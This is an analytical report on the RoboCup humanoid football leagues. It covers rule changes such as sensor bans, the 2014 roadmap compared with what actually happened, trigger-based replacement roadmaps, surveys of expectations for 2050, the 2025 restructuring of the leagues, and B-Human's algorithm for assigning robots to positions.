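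The rules ban some sensors for a different reason. Team Osaka's robot won the football tournament twice in a row with a camera system in its head that saw in every direction at once, so it never had to look around for the ball. After long discussions, most participants concluded that a humanoid robot should have human-like senses as well as a human-like body, and the committee banned all-round vision. It also banned active sensors, which send out light, sound or radio waves and measure the reflection, as laser scanners do.

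Osaka's titles show that all-round vision worked. The evidence about laser scanners is weaker, since Baltes and colleagues say that banning them made little difference to teams that had relied on colour cameras from the beginning. The 2005 rules forbade only cameras on the legs. The 2006 rules excluded active sensors but set no limit on the field of view. By 2015 a robot was allowed at most two cameras and a 180-degree field of view, and it was not supposed to be able to see both goals from the centre of the field.

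The committee went on tightening the limits. The 2015 rules let a robot turn its head 135 degrees to either side, but the 2024 rules allowed only 90. The 2015 rules also allowed robots to measure magnetic fields, whereas the 2024 rules forbade them to use the Earth's. On a symmetrical field, a compass would have let robots easily tell one goal from the other, undoing the change of 2013.

Osaka's rivals stood to gain from banning its camera, and they took part in the discussions. The ban is still defensible, because a robot that can see in all directions at once would be a strange opponent for human players. But the official reason for it has since changed. RoboCup's *Newsletter #1*, which introduced the merged league, bans all-round cameras, laser scanners and compasses "to ensure equal conditions for all robots". The league could lift a ban meant only to ensure equality once every robot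 had a laser scanner, but a ban meant to keep robots human-like would have to be permanent.

The merger relaxed the rules in two more ways. In 2024 a KidSize robot had to be able to get up after a fall. The 2026 rules admit robots that can't, but penalise them whenever they stay down. The organisers also left out the "visual referee" from the former Standard Platform League, which required robots to read the referee's gestures. They said they might bring it back as a technical challenge and consider it for matches later.

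### Keeping the test hard, or keeping the league alive

RoboCup says it changes the rules each year to promote research and bring the game closer to the real world. A sceptic could answer that the rules follow what teams can afford and what spectators like to watch. Neither explanation fits all the rules, and which fits better depends largely on what a change costs.

The rule changes that affect robots' vision support the official explanation. Between 2006 and 2015 the committee removed the poles, lamps, coloured goals and orange ball, and none of them had returned by the 2024 rules. Most teams could adapt by changing their software. The changes didn't help spectators, who would have found an orange ball easier to follow.

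The rules about the number and size of robots fit the sceptic's explanation better. The 2015 appendix promised more players in the following years, but KidSize teams still had four in 2024. Baltes and colleagues had already admitted that few teams would be able to afford eleven robots, and they saw joint teams as a possible solution. Matches had two ten-minute halves in 2006 and had not become longer by 2015 because of the batteries, a technical limit that money alone would not have removed.

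The 2026 rules reflect financial limits. If one team chooses the smaller Foundation format, both teams must play it, so the team with fewer robots decides the size of the match. The exception is the Middle Division, where the Advanced format was compulsory from the quarter-finals. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Call for Participation* invites teams to apply without a full set of robots and encourages joint entries. The committee chose the goal dimensions so that it could buy the goals off the shelf. B-Human reports that by 2026 most matches at RoboCup events were three a side, with some at five a side. The eleven-a-side match in Incheon was much larger than the league's regular formats.

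A regional event the same year, RoboCup Asia-Pacific (2026), planned five-a-side matches in Beijing on a field of 22 by 14 m for both middle-sized and large robots, and attributed its adjustments to the latest advances in humanoid robots. That field has more than twice the area of the largest one for middle-sized robots in the world championship's rules. The organisers in Incheon had thought they were unlikely to use a field of that size at all. This suggests that by 2026 the better teams could do more than the championship's formats required.

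The two aims also conflict over who writes the rules. The teams that vote for the technical committee know what their robots can do and how much money they have. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *RoboCup 2026* (2026) gave each team one vote for the committee and told candidates to declare any conflicts of interest. Declarations help with a member who sells robots, for example, but not with the interest all the teams share in rules they can afford.

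The new league has started to assess how good the robots are separately from deciding who may play. Its second newsletter announced fitness tests to monitor the league's progress, and a robot that fails them can still enter the tournament.

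## Dated roadmaps and forecasts, checked against events

Each rulebook covers a single tournament, but in 2014 the Humanoid League's technical committee also wrote down what the rules should look like every five years from 2015 to 2040. Three of those years have passed, so we can already compare this plan with what happened, which we can't yet do with the 2050 goal.

### The plan of 2014

Committee member Marcell Missura compiled the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014), which the committee described as a rough plan of milestones. Large changes would take effect every five years so that the league would develop steadily. The three size classes would become two and then one as the minimum height rose.

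| Year | Shortest robot allowed | Field length | Players a side | Length of a half | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 cm | 10 m | 4 | 10 min | Robots |
| 2020 | 60 cm | 20 m | 6 | 20 min | Robots |
| 2025 | 80 cm | 30 m | 6 | 25 min | Robots |
| 2030 | 100 cm | 50 m | 8 | 30 min | Also an amateur human team |
| 2035 | 120 cm | 70 m | 8 | 35 min | Also junior champions |
| 2040 | 140 cm | 90–120 m | 11 | 45 min | Humans in every match |

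The committee offered itself as a possible amateur team for 2030. In side contests that year, robots would try to score against a human goalkeeper, stop a human striker and outrun the president of RoboCup. A "robot shower" in 2035 would prepare them for rain and dirt, and by 2040 they would race an Olympic champion. Matches in 2040 would be played outdoors on grass under all of FIFA's rules, including offside. The plan left ten years between the first complete match and a victory over the world champions.

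The minimum height rises by 20 cm every five years, and the field grows by 10 or 20 m each time. The steps are so even that the committee probably worked backwards from 2040 instead of basing them on how fast robots were improving.

### How the targets for 2020 and 2025 turned out

Most of the changes planned for 2015 happened, including the switch to artificial grass, but the field stayed at 9 m and the smallest robots played with a size 1 ball instead of the planned size 5. This is a weak test of the committee's foresight, because the committee was planning the next summer's tournament.

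The later targets are a better test. The table scores them against *RoboCup Soccer Humanoid League Laws of the Game 2019/2020* (2019), the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League call for teams for 2025, the 2024 field sizes, and the rules of the merged league in 2026. "Late" means the rules began to allow the target after its date, even if few matches used it.

| Target | Due | What happened in regular competition | Score |
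|---|---|---|---|
| Robots at least 60 cm tall | 2020 | Minimum of 40 cm | Missed |
| 20 m field | 2020 | 9 m or 14 m; up to 22 m allowed for large robots in 2026 | Late |
| Six players | 2020 | Four or two; up to seven allowed for small robots in 2026 | Late |
| 20-minute halves | 2020 | 10 minutes | Missed |
| One class for all sizes | 2020 | Two classes, then three divisions in 2026 | Missed |
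| Restarts and substitutions without human help | 2020 | Referees placed the ball, and handlers could pick up robots | Missed |
| Robots at least 80 cm tall | 2025 | Minimum of 40 cm | Missed |
| 30 m field | 2025 | 14 m in 2024; 22 m at most in 2026 | Missed |
| Six players | 2025 | Up to seven allowed for small robots in 2026 | Late |
| 25-minute halves | 2025 | Matches still lasted twenty minutes in 2026 | Missed |

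Of the ten targets, the league missed seven and reached three late, and it reached those three mainly in its rules rather than in matches. RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026) permits seven small robots a side, but B-Human describes most matches at RoboCup events as three a side, and the organisers had not expected to use the 22 m field in Incheon.

The side contests did slightly better. The committee had planned five for 2020, and that year's rulebook included two of them, the high kick and recovery from a push. It left out running, kicking while running and a speed test. The roadmap scheduled a jumping contest for 2025, but Gerndt and colleagues describe a high-jump challenge already planned for 2015.

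The pandemic explains only part of this. It stopped matches between physical robots for two years, but the committee published the 2020 rules on 23 December 2019, and it had given up on the roadmap's dates the previous June. The pandemic better explains the missed 2025 targets. Two extra years would move them to 2027, and the move to six players would count as early, but the league would still have to double the minimum height and lengthen its largest field by 8 m within a year.

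Robots did not grow as the roadmap assumed. TeenSize, the middle size class, closed because its robots were getting smaller, whereas the committee had expected the classes to merge because small robots would disappear. Five TeenSize teams had robots taller than 90 cm in 2017, and one did in 2018. By 2019 every TeenSize team had a robot between 80 and 90 cm, which was small enough for KidSize. *The RoboCup Humanoid League on the Road to 2050* (Paetzel and Hofer, 2019) reported that the robots in Sydney that year still started at 40 cm, a year before the minimum was due to reach 60 cm.

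Seven years later, the larger robots had become popular without a minimum height requirement. According to the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026), 22 teams played in the Large Division, 18 in the Small and 16 in the Middle. Smaller robots may also enter the Large Division, but before 2014 neither of the two larger classes had attracted more than about six teams. Part of the reason for the growth is that teams could now buy or borrow a robot, and Booster, a Chinese manufacturer, lent some out for the tournament.

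### Demonstrations ahead of schedule

Some of the most ambitious events on the roadmap have taken place early, as exhibitions. It scheduled the first match against amateur humans for 2030. In Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026), the RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi says that she played against the winning humanoid team in 2025. The humans won, but she found the robots "surprisingly fast". The human players were the kind of opponents the committee had in mind, but the roadmap asked for competitive games, and Rossi doesn't give the score.

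Similarly, teams of eleven robots, planned for 2040, played a match in Incheon in 2026. B-Human calls it a demonstration game, and the official results do not list it. The match had the number of players in the roadmap but met none of the other conditions for 2040 (45-minute halves, natural grass, offside and human opponents).

So the league was behind schedule on its regular matches but ahead on its exhibitions. An exhibition needs only a few good robots and willing organisers for one afternoon, while a rule for regular matches applies to every team, including those that can barely afford to come.

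### From dates to triggers, 2019 to 2022

In June 2019 the technical committee drafted a replacement for the roadmap, then updated the short-term part the following January. The RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2020 to 2050* (2020) gives three reasons for dropping the old dates. The first is that research advances more by breakthroughs than by steady increments, which makes it poorly suited to a long schedule. The second is that abolishing KidSize in 2020 had become unrealistic, because that class had more applications in 2019 than the other two combined. The third is that the old roadmap did not link the missing skills to research topics.

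This was partly a change of mind among the same people. Jacky Baltes and Soroush Sadeghnejad had contributed to the 2014 plan and sat on the 2019 committee. They and their colleagues also consulted the teams through workshops and polls. The RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap Discussion*, the notes from one meeting, lists fourteen participants, half of them committee members. Only five of the teams present had a full-size field at home, by the size then in use rather than the planned size. The participants judged it still too dangerous to play against a person. When they voted on which scientific challenges interested them most, faster robots came first with five votes, followed by uneven surfaces with three.

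The new roadmap sets performance thresholds instead of years. Before the field can grow, robots must be able to cross the current field in 20 seconds and kick the ball half the field's length. The committee measures speed as the greatest distance a robot covers in any five seconds, and at least three teams must reach the threshold. The committee must then announce the larger field about two years ahead so that teams and local organisers can prepare. The table shows the steps for the largest robots.

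| Current field | Speed required | Kick required | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 9 m | 0.7 m/s | 7 m | 3 a side on 21 × 14 m |
| 21 × 14 m | 1.05 m/s | 10.5 m | 4 a side on 32 × 21 m |
| 32 × 21 m | 1.6 m/s | 16 m | 6 a side on 43 × 32 m |
| 43 × 32 m | 2.15 m/s | 21.5 m | 8 a side on 65 × 43 m |
| 65 × 43 m | 3.25 m/s | 32.5 m | 11 a side on 105 × 70 m |

If the committee took the five steps one at a time, with two years' notice for each, the largest robots would need at least ten years to reach a full pitch. The last threshold, 3.25 m/s, is under 12 km/h, which an amateur runner can keep up for some time, while professional footballers sprint at more than 30 km/h. The triggers indicate when robots can use a full pitch, which is much easier than winning on it.

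The committee tied longer halves to the "Don't Mess Up Period", its name for the time a robot plays without human help. Halves would grow from 10 to 15 minutes once robots averaged five minutes without help, and to 45 minutes once they averaged fifteen. The committee chose this measure because several teams relied on picking up their robots every few minutes to reset them.

The offside rule would require teams of at least six players and robots that can locate themselves and their opponents to within a fiftieth of the field's length, or 28 cm on a 14 m field. The committee printed the accuracy condition backwards, requiring an error larger than a fiftieth, and had not corrected it two years later.

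The new plan kept much of the 2014 one. Teams would still grow to six, eight and eleven players, and halves would still lengthen to 45 minutes. It dropped the minimum heights, the single size class, the matches against amateurs and junior champions, and the race against RoboCup's president. The committee wanted to move matches outdoors but could not agree on what should trigger the move.

In the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022), the committee left all the long-term triggers unchanged and revised only the plans for the next year or two. Because there had been no in-person tournament since 2019, several changes planned for 2020 took effect in 2022, including the end of TeenSize and the rule that every robot must walk to its starting position by itself. The committee no longer gave a date for a planned open competition with few limits on hardware. It kept its next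 major rule update in 2023 but warned that the pandemic might delay it.

Triggers have an advantage over dates because they keep the rules from getting far ahead of what the robots can do, but someone has to take the measurements. The committee proposed recording matches with several calibrated cameras and having people mark the positions of the robots and the ball. It acknowledged that this would need new software, a lot of human work and an agreed protocol, so it planned to introduce the measurements gradually. It also wanted to update the long-term part of the roadmap every year after the tournament, with the next update due in 2020. The 2022 version still gives 2020 as the year of the next update. The RoboCup Humanoid League rules page lists that version as the current roadmap, beside the final rules for 2025.

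The merged league did not follow the triggers either. Under the 2020 draft, small robots would have gone from four to six a side on a field of 14 by 9 m. In 2026 the limit rose to seven a side, and the field stayed at 9 by 6 m. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League newsletter attributes the new divisions to long discussions among committee members and trustees and does not mention measured speeds or kicks.

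The same newsletter also outlines a plan to raise the Small Division's size limits over the next few years until only two categories remain. One would be for robots that could play with children of up to ten, and the other for robots that could compete with teenagers and adults. Neither category has a date. Rossi said in January 2026 that the merged league would develop its own new roadmap.

### A roadmap for a league about to end

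By contrast, the RoboCup Middle Size League's committee planned year by year up to 2030 in its *Roadmap for Rules and Regulations* (29 June 2025). For each change, it stated who had to act and whether teams would need new hardware or software. It also tried to keep each year's total work within what every team could manage.

The committee planned to introduce play with arbitrary balls in stages. It had tried this as a technical challenge and abandoned it because no team succeeded, but it thought machine learning had since made the task feasible. In 2025 teams could practise with several balls. In 2026 the organisers would draw one from a set of five, 10 to 20 minutes before the match, and each team could veto one ball. From 2028 the referee would choose a ball just before kick-off, leaving no time to adjust the software.

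The plans for human opponents were more ambitious than anything in the Humanoid League's triggers. Every year the winning Middle Size team played against people, and the committee wanted the other teams to do so too. In 2026 each team would play one compulsory match against humans in safety gear. The score would not count, but a team whose robots were unsafe or not working would be penalized in the competition. In 2027 every first-round match would be robots against humans, and a draw would decide which team supplied the human players and which supplied the robots.

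The committee let the robots keep their wheels and radio links. It argued that a league should add human-like limits only after its robots could play an attractive, even match against people. The Humanoid League had started with human-like bodies and put off the human opponents. Both orders are reasonable, but the Middle Size League's would have produced data much sooner on how people and robots behave in a shared match.

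The Middle Size League ended before anyone could attempt the compulsory human matches on its roadmap, so it would be unfair to score them as missed. According to a message from RoboCup to the league's teams, committee members decided on a new direction during RoboCup 2025, held from 15 to 21 July, as the trustees' wishes became clearer. That decision, which led to the end of the league, came about three weeks after the date on the roadmap. RoboCup also asked the teams how their work could help the humanoid league and ease the move there. The committee had avoided the Humanoid League's mistake of planning too far ahead, but its plan failed because of this change in direction, which was unrelated to the robots.

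### What people in RoboCup expected

The roadmaps record what committees wanted. The best evidence of what people expected is the same survey that ranked locomotion as the most important research area. *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers, 2023) reports 39 answers to an online questionnaire sent to RoboCup's general mailing list and those of all its leagues. The respondents had taken part in RoboCup for nine and a half years on average. Seventeen were students and twelve were professors, and sixteen had experience of the Humanoid League.

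Survey respondents predicted when the first full game between humans and robots would take place. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2100, with a median of 2040. One person wrote 9999, which the researchers took to mean never, and two gave years that had already passed.

Another question asked for the final score of a match in 2050.

| Expected result in 2050 | Respondents | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|
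| Humans win | 27 | Median 5 goals, mean 12.9 |
| Robots win | 8 | Median 2.5 goals, mean 3.5 |
| Draw | 4 | – |

Thirty-one of the 39 people predicted a loss or a draw for the robots in 2050, and either result would miss the goal. Fourteen thought the robots would not score at all. The gap between the median and the mean shows that a few people expected a rout.

The respondents had good reason to be hopeful, so their pessimism is striking. But the survey supports only limited conclusions. Thirty-nine volunteers from mailing lists are a small sample, and nobody knows how they differ from the people who didn't respond. The researchers asked for a score rather than a probability. Someone who gave the robots a 40% chance would still have predicted a human win, so eight optimists out of 39 don't imply a 21% chance of a robot win. The question also covered a single match, while the goal allows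 repeated attempts.

The question about the first full game is even harder to interpret because its resolution criteria are missing. "Full" could refer to eleven players, ninety minutes or FIFA's complete rules. The two respondents who named a past year may have been thinking of exhibition matches against the Middle Size robots. The median answer was 2040, the year in which the Humanoid League's first roadmap planned for every team to play humans under FIFA's rules. Some respondents probably knew that date, and it may have influenced their answers.

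The answers may also be out of date. The researchers describe 2040 as two decades after the survey, so they probably collected the responses in the early 2020s, before the 2025 match that Rossi played in and before humanoids played eleven a side. These events may not justify much higher expectations, though, because the humans won in 2025 and the match in Incheon had no human players.

In 2015, Gerndt and colleagues assumed that each generation of robots needs three to five years to develop and mature, which left seven to twelve generations before 2050. They compared this with the time a human team might need to rise from the lowest division to the top one. The same assumption leaves five to eight generations from 2026. This calculation gives the number of generations left but not how much each will improve on the last, so it is not a forecast.

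The length of a generation is also less certain than it was. In 2015 many teams still designed their own robots. Rossi now warns that a leading machine may be out of date in a year or two, which is one reason the merged league did not adopt a single model for everyone. At that pace there would be 12 to 24 generations left before 2050. A newly bought robot does not necessarily play better football, though, because the team has to adapt its software to each new body.

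### Why the steps moved and 2050 did not

The technical committee dropped its intermediate targets for 2020 about a year before they were due, when teams would soon have had to buy bigger robots and organisers would have had to find bigger halls. Rossi said in 2026 that the 2050 goal remained unchanged and that the path towards it would need adjusting. Nobody has yet had to pay for the 2050 match, so keeping that date is no evidence that the robots are on course.

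The missed steps are not strong evidence that RoboCup is off course either. RoboCup can't require a minimum height or a longer field until the poorest teams are ready, but the final match needs only one team, which could be assembled from the best robots of several universities. A league could therefore fall decades behind on field size while its leading robots improved quickly.

This suggests that the committee set dates for the wrong things. Most of the 2014 targets describe equipment and playing conditions, and few describe something a robot can do. The race against RoboCup's president is an exception. It would be easy to judge if the distance were fixed, but its difficulty depends on who holds the office. Peak speed and kicking distance, the measures in the 2020 draft, are better because they don't depend on who is president and one good team can set a record.

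The draft has no dates, however, so it can't be used to tell whether progress is late. By 2019 anyone could see that the 2014 plan had failed and ask why, and the committee's answers were useful. Under the draft, robots that reached 0.7 m/s in 2043 would meet the goal just as well as robots that reached it in 2023.

The committee could have kept both the triggers and the dates by using the triggers to decide rule changes and publishing, next to each trigger, the year in which it expected three teams to pass it. A wrong guess would not affect the teams, because no rule would depend on it, and after a few tournaments the errors would show whether the league tends to expect too much or too little. The 2014 roadmap provides only one such record, which does not separate what the robots could not do from what the teams could not afford.

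## Several leagues for one goal, and the decision to end most of them

The Humanoid League's roadmaps included a full match between two-legged robots, but simulated players and small wheeled robots were playing eleven a side years before any humanoids did. RoboCup had divided football among several leagues, each working on some parts of the game and ignoring others. In July 2025, RoboCup's trustees decided to end most of these leagues as international competitions.

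### What each league left out

In 1997 no humanoid could play football, so the founders let researchers start with whichever parts of the game they had equipment for. Manuela Veloso, a co-founder of RoboCup, recalls in AIhub's *A history of RoboCup with Manuela Veloso* (2026) that the three original leagues followed the founders' research. Her group at Carnegie Mellon worked on small robots under an overhead camera, Minoru Asada had larger wheeled robots, and Itsuki Noda wanted a simulator so that more people could take part. Veloso suggested table tennis tables as pitches because they are the same everywhere. The small robots played on one table and the larger robots on nine.

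Veloso misremembers the 1997 tournament as being in Osaka instead of Nagoya, but she knew firsthand who had wanted which league. The founders seem to have divided the game according to their interests, without first working out which skills the final match would need.

The table describes the football leagues as they were in their last seasons before the changes.

| League | Players a side | Who chooses the moves | What the players see | Main omissions |
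|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Simulation | 11 | One program per player | Data from the match server | Bodies, realistic physics |
| 3D Simulation | 11 | One program per player | Labelled objects with direction and distance | Camera images, real motors |
| Small Size | 11, or 6 in the lower division | One computer per team | Positions from cameras above the field | Legs, onboard vision, independent players |
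| Middle Size | 5 | The robots | Whatever their own sensors detect | Legs, full teams |
| Standard Platform | Up to 7 | The robots | Images from their own cameras | Robot design, human size |
| Humanoid | 3 or 4 | The robots | Images from their own cameras | Full teams, fast play |

The simulation leagues let researchers study eleven-player teamwork without buying a robot. Klaus Dorer and Stefan Glaser, who help run the 3D league, explain how it works in Robohub's *Tackling the 3D Simulation League* (2025). Twenty-two programs connect to a server, and each controls every motor of one simulated NAO. A program receives only what its own robot would sense, within 60 degrees of straight ahead and with some random error, and it can communicate with its teammates only through the server. Until 2025 the league used a simulator from the early 2000s, when computers could handle 22 players only if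 the physics was simplified. A simulated robot could stamp on the ground without falling over, so a walk that worked in the simulator did not transfer easily to a real NAO.

The Small Size League specialised in fast coordination. Under the rules in the RoboCup Federation's *Small Size League* (2026), a robot must fit inside a circle 18 cm across and stand no more than 15 cm tall, and the main field measures 12 by 9 m. The robots can drive at 4 metres a second, according to Nicolai Ommer of the league's executive committee in Robohub's *An interview with Nicolai Ommer* (2025). Since 2010 the league has run one shared camera system for both sides, so teams no longer have to write vision software. Each team's central computer plans the play and radios commands to its robots.

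This arrangement let teams work on problems that did not arise with humanoids, which were too slow. The Small Size committee lowered the limit on kicking speed from 10 metres a second to 8 and then to 6.5, because it wanted more passing and no robot could catch a faster ball. One year the CMDragons team used software that learned during matches to favour any strategy that had just produced a goal. Opponents kept reacting in the same way, so CMDragons scored repeatedly with the same move.

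Middle Size robots had to find a full-size football with their own sensors. According to Rossi and colleagues, the robots used laser scanners to map their surroundings in three dimensions. They moved on wheels, so their builders didn't have to work out how to keep them balanced.

In the Standard Platform League every team had the same robot, so a better result came from better software, and teams could run each other's programs. B-Human has published its code after every RoboCup since 2008, and its *Open Research Challenge* counts at least 35 other teams that have used some of it. But the league's robot, the NAO, would not have been allowed in the Humanoid League because its sensors and body proportions broke that league's rules.

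The Humanoid League required robots to have humanlike bodies and senses, and accepted small teams and slow matches as a result. Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues write that people largely regard it as the league working most diligently towards the 2050 goal. They offer no data for this, and at least two of the three had worked in that league. But the goal does require humanoids, and for years no other league required teams to build or buy robots with humanlike proportions.

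From about 2000 RoboCup also added contests outside football, starting with a junior competition for schoolchildren and a rescue league. Household and factory contests followed. Like the rescue league, they have their own aims and are not steps towards beating a football team. Veloso says RoboCup added them because many researchers were already working on such robots and the organisers did not want anyone to feel excluded. She also thinks they "diluted a little bit the goal of 2050".

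### The announcement of July 2025

The trustees published the RoboCup Federation's *Re-Imagining RoboCup* (2025) on 20 July, while that year's tournament in Salvador, Brazil, was still under way. The notice, signed by the federation's president, Ubbo Visser, listed these changes to the international event:

- The Standard Platform League and the Humanoid League's KidSize class would start merging at once and form one league by 2026.
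- 2027 would be the last year for the Small Size, Middle Size and football simulation leagues, "as long as we have sufficient participation".
- The rescue simulation league would stop being a separate contest after 2025.
- The two household leagues would become one.
- The two industrial contests would merge into a Smart Manufacturing League for 2026 and 2027.

The trustees did not say how many teams would be enough. As worded, the condition could end a league before 2027 if too few teams came, but it gives no league a way to continue after that year. All the leagues may continue at regional events. The trustees also invited proposals for using the football leagues as a bridge between the junior and senior competitions.

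The merger went further than the notice had promised. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League took in the whole Humanoid League, including the larger robots.

The trustees also planned to bring humanoids into the household, industrial and rescue contests. *RoboCupIndustrial*, a page on the RoboCup 2026 website, connects the new manufacturing league with a long-term vision of humanoid and general-purpose robots. Contests that RoboCup added to accommodate other research are therefore moving towards the same kind of robot as the football leagues.

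### What will happen to simulation

The notices seem to disagree about simulation. Under the federation's notice, the football simulation leagues end after 2027. But the Small Size League's committees told their teams, in *Major Updates Regarding the Future of the Small Size League*, that all football leagues would converge on two-legged robots by 2028 and that the new leagues would concern "humanoid robotics and simulation only". The RoboCup Middle Size League committee sent its teams the same sentence. A reader of either letter could conclude that simulated football would continue.

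The federation's notice has more authority, because the letters are summaries by committees of other leagues and both refer readers to the notice. Both statements could also be true if the existing simulation leagues end after 2027 and the leagues that replace the current ones from 2028 include a contest between simulated humanoids. Neither letter names or describes such a contest, so it is too early to count on one.

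The 3D league has been preparing for this kind of future. At Easter 2025, Glaser began writing a new simulator based on MuJoCo, a physics engine that many machine-learning researchers already use. The league tested it that July in a contest to see how far a single robot could kick a ball. According to the RoboCup Soccer Simulation League's *Call for Participation RoboCup 2026 Soccer Simulation 3D League* (2025), the organisers dropped the old simulator for 2026. The new one models the Booster T1, a commercial humanoid that many teams with physical robots also use, and the organisers invited those teams to enter. They also reported that a behaviour trained in a third simulator had worked in the new one and on a real T1 without further training.

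Dorer wants teams with real robots to practise in the simulator. A team that owns two to five robots needs twice as many to stage a match against itself, but a simulator can supply both sides. The 2D league is less useful to a programme built around humanoids because its players are flat figures without legs. The league still issued a call for 2026, with its main tournaments unchanged.

### The reasons and the reactions

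The trustees justified the changes in general terms, citing the unprecedented pace of progress in robotics and AI and "a unique historical opportunity". Veloso gives more specific reasons. Researchers can now buy a humanoid, whereas they used to have to build one, which few groups wanted to do. Other organisers have begun to hold humanoid football events, and she fears someone else will take over the subject if RoboCup doesn't concentrate on it. She also thinks the competition had stalled, with the same teams, people, rules and kind of research results every year.

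Ommer, whose team had won the Small Size title four years in a row, had described part of this problem a few weeks before the announcement. Small Size teams consist largely of undergraduates who leave when they graduate, and their successors struggle even to reproduce what they achieved. He said this was why the league doesn't take large steps forward, though he valued it as training for the students.

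The figures for 2026 support Veloso's point about buying robots. UT Austin (2026) reports that the field its team played in grew from four teams in 2025 to 22, many of them using the T1. Some of this growth came from the merger, which left former Standard Platform teams looking for a new robot. Veloso hoped for 100 humanoid teams in 2027, but the three divisions had 56 entries in 2026, so the league would have to nearly double in a year.

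The Standard Platform League needed another robot whatever the trustees decided. B-Human wrote in 2025 that it considered the NAO "exhausted" as a route to the 2050 goal after more than 17 years, especially for research on movement, and that the company behind the robot no longer existed.

RoboCup's sponsors include Unitree, Fourier and Booster, which all make humanoids, and the trustees have arranged discounts on commercial robots for teams that want to switch. The discounts help the teams, but the sponsors also gain when a competition with several kinds of robot narrows to the kind they sell. That is a reason to judge the decision on Veloso's arguments rather than on the number of robots sold. Alessandra Rossi said in an AIhub interview in January 2026 that the league would stay open to several models, including the teams' own designs.

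The committees of the affected leagues had little part in the decision. The Small Size committees wrote that they had "only just found out about the new direction" during the 2025 tournament. The Middle Size letter is almost identical, but in the same passage it says that committee members had "decided" the direction. The Small Size wording is more plausible, since both letters begin by attributing the action to the trustees. Changes to a league's rules usually go through months of discussion with team leaders, but these teams learned that their leagues were ending after the decision had been made.

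The Small Size committees met their teams online on 9 August and then sent out questionnaires, which 20 teams and 48 individuals answered. The committees published the answers in *Small Size League Community Survey Result* that December.

| Answer | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Team plans to stay in Small Size and attend regional events | 85% | 17 of 20 teams |
| Team is worried about funding | 75% | 15 of 20 teams |
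| Team is worried about support from its university or organisation | 55% | 11 of 20 teams |
| Team may stop taking part | 20% | 4 of 20 teams |
| Person is interested in moving to the humanoid league | 15% | About 7 of 48 people |

Seventeen and four add up to more than twenty, so at least one team both planned to stay and thought it might have to stop. This suggests that "plan to stay" sometimes expressed a hope. The members who replied were also probably the ones who cared most about the league. Still, the low interest in humanoids is a problem for the trustees, who wrote that they looked forward to "transitioning all the scientific advancements" of these leagues to humanoid football. Humanoid teams can use published methods without their inventors, but much of what a team knows about making robots cooperate is not in its papers. Several members said they were proud of building their own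 robots and feared losing that work if everyone bought commercial ones.

The committees plan to name one regional event each year after 2027 the "SSL World Cup", so that teams from different continents keep playing each other. This would preserve the contest but probably not the funding. Members fear that universities and sponsors will pay less for a league without international status.

Veloso, who took part in the Small Size League for 20 years and represented it among the trustees, says she is not sure she is happy about its removal. She supports the decision because she expects humanoid football to have more effect on robotics, and suggests RoboCup could review the decision in five or ten years. Rossi described the reactions as a mixture of excitement and passion that varied by league, and said many questions were still open half a year after the announcement.

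### Did the other leagues help the humanoids?

The trustees' plan assumes that work in the other leagues is useful to humanoid football. One of the two teams in the first eleven-a-side humanoid match in 2026 has described its software in detail, which offers a way to check this assumption. Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026) write in *B-Human '26* that they adopted some methods from the simulation and Small Size leagues, which had coordinated large teams for much longer.

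B-Human's software organises the team in layers. Before the match, the team chooses a strategy, which contains several tactics. Each tactic is a formation, such as 112, which has one defender, one midfielder and two forwards. The robots vote on when to change tactics, depending on where the ball has been and how many players are available. The software then assigns each position to a robot, and the robot's role determines how it moves around that position. Hasselbring and colleagues compare this structure to systems that teams used more than 20 years ago, citing one by Reis, Lau and Oliveira (2001) for simulated players and one by Browning, Bruce, Bowling and Veloso (2005) for Small Size robots.

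The clearest case of transfer is the step that matches robots to positions, which mathematicians call an assignment problem. Suppose that robots A and B must fill positions X and Y, at these distances:

| | To X | To Y |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0 m | 5 m |
| Robot B | 5 m | 8 m |

If A stays at X and B goes to Y, B walks 8 m. If they swap, they walk 10 m in total, but each walks only 5 m. The robots all move at once, so the swap completes the formation sooner. B-Human's rule is to make the longest walk as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. MacAlpine, Barrera and Stone developed the rule for simulated football at the University of Texas at Austin.

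The simplest method is to try every possible matching of players to positions. Six outfield players, the most that B-Human had in the Standard Platform League, can fill six positions in 720 ways. Ten can fill ten positions in 3,628,800 ways, and checking them all took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The robot's software runs 60 times a second, so it has less than 17 milliseconds to do everything in each cycle.

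Operations researchers have had a much faster algorithm, the Hungarian method, since 1955. It finds the matching with the lowest total cost without going through all of them, but the lowest total is the wrong target, as the example shows. B-Human therefore changes the costs first, using an approach that MacAlpine, Price and Stone published in 2015:

1. Sort all the distances from shortest to longest. In the example the order is 0, 5, 5, 8.
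2. Replace each distance with a power of two according to its place in the order, and give equal distances the same number. The distances become 1, 2, 2 and 8.
3. Run the Hungarian method on the new numbers.

Each number is now larger than the sum of all the smaller numbers a matching could contain, so shortening the other walks can't make up for lengthening the longest one. In the example, the first matching adds up to 1 + 8 = 9 and the swap to 2 + 2 = 4, so the method picks the swap. Eleven players and eleven positions give 121 distances, and the resulting numbers fit into the 128 bits that a modern processor can handle easily. The new method is about 7,000 times faster than trying every matching and takes well under a millisecond.

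B-Human still had to adapt the approach to robots that make their own decisions. A Small Size team could solve the problem once on its central computer, but each B-Human robot solves it for all its teammates, and they must all reach the same answer. Each robot therefore uses the position it last sent by radio rather than its more recent estimate of where it is, so that all of them work with the same numbers unless a message gets lost.

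This is good evidence that the simulation leagues contributed something specific, but how much it mattered is less clear. The Hungarian method came from outside RoboCup, and a competent programmer without the simulation papers might have found another fast solution. Hasselbring and colleagues did not test a simpler assignment method in matches, so nobody knows how many goals this one added. The passing and much of the positioning came from B-Human's own NAO software, developed for the Standard Platform League.

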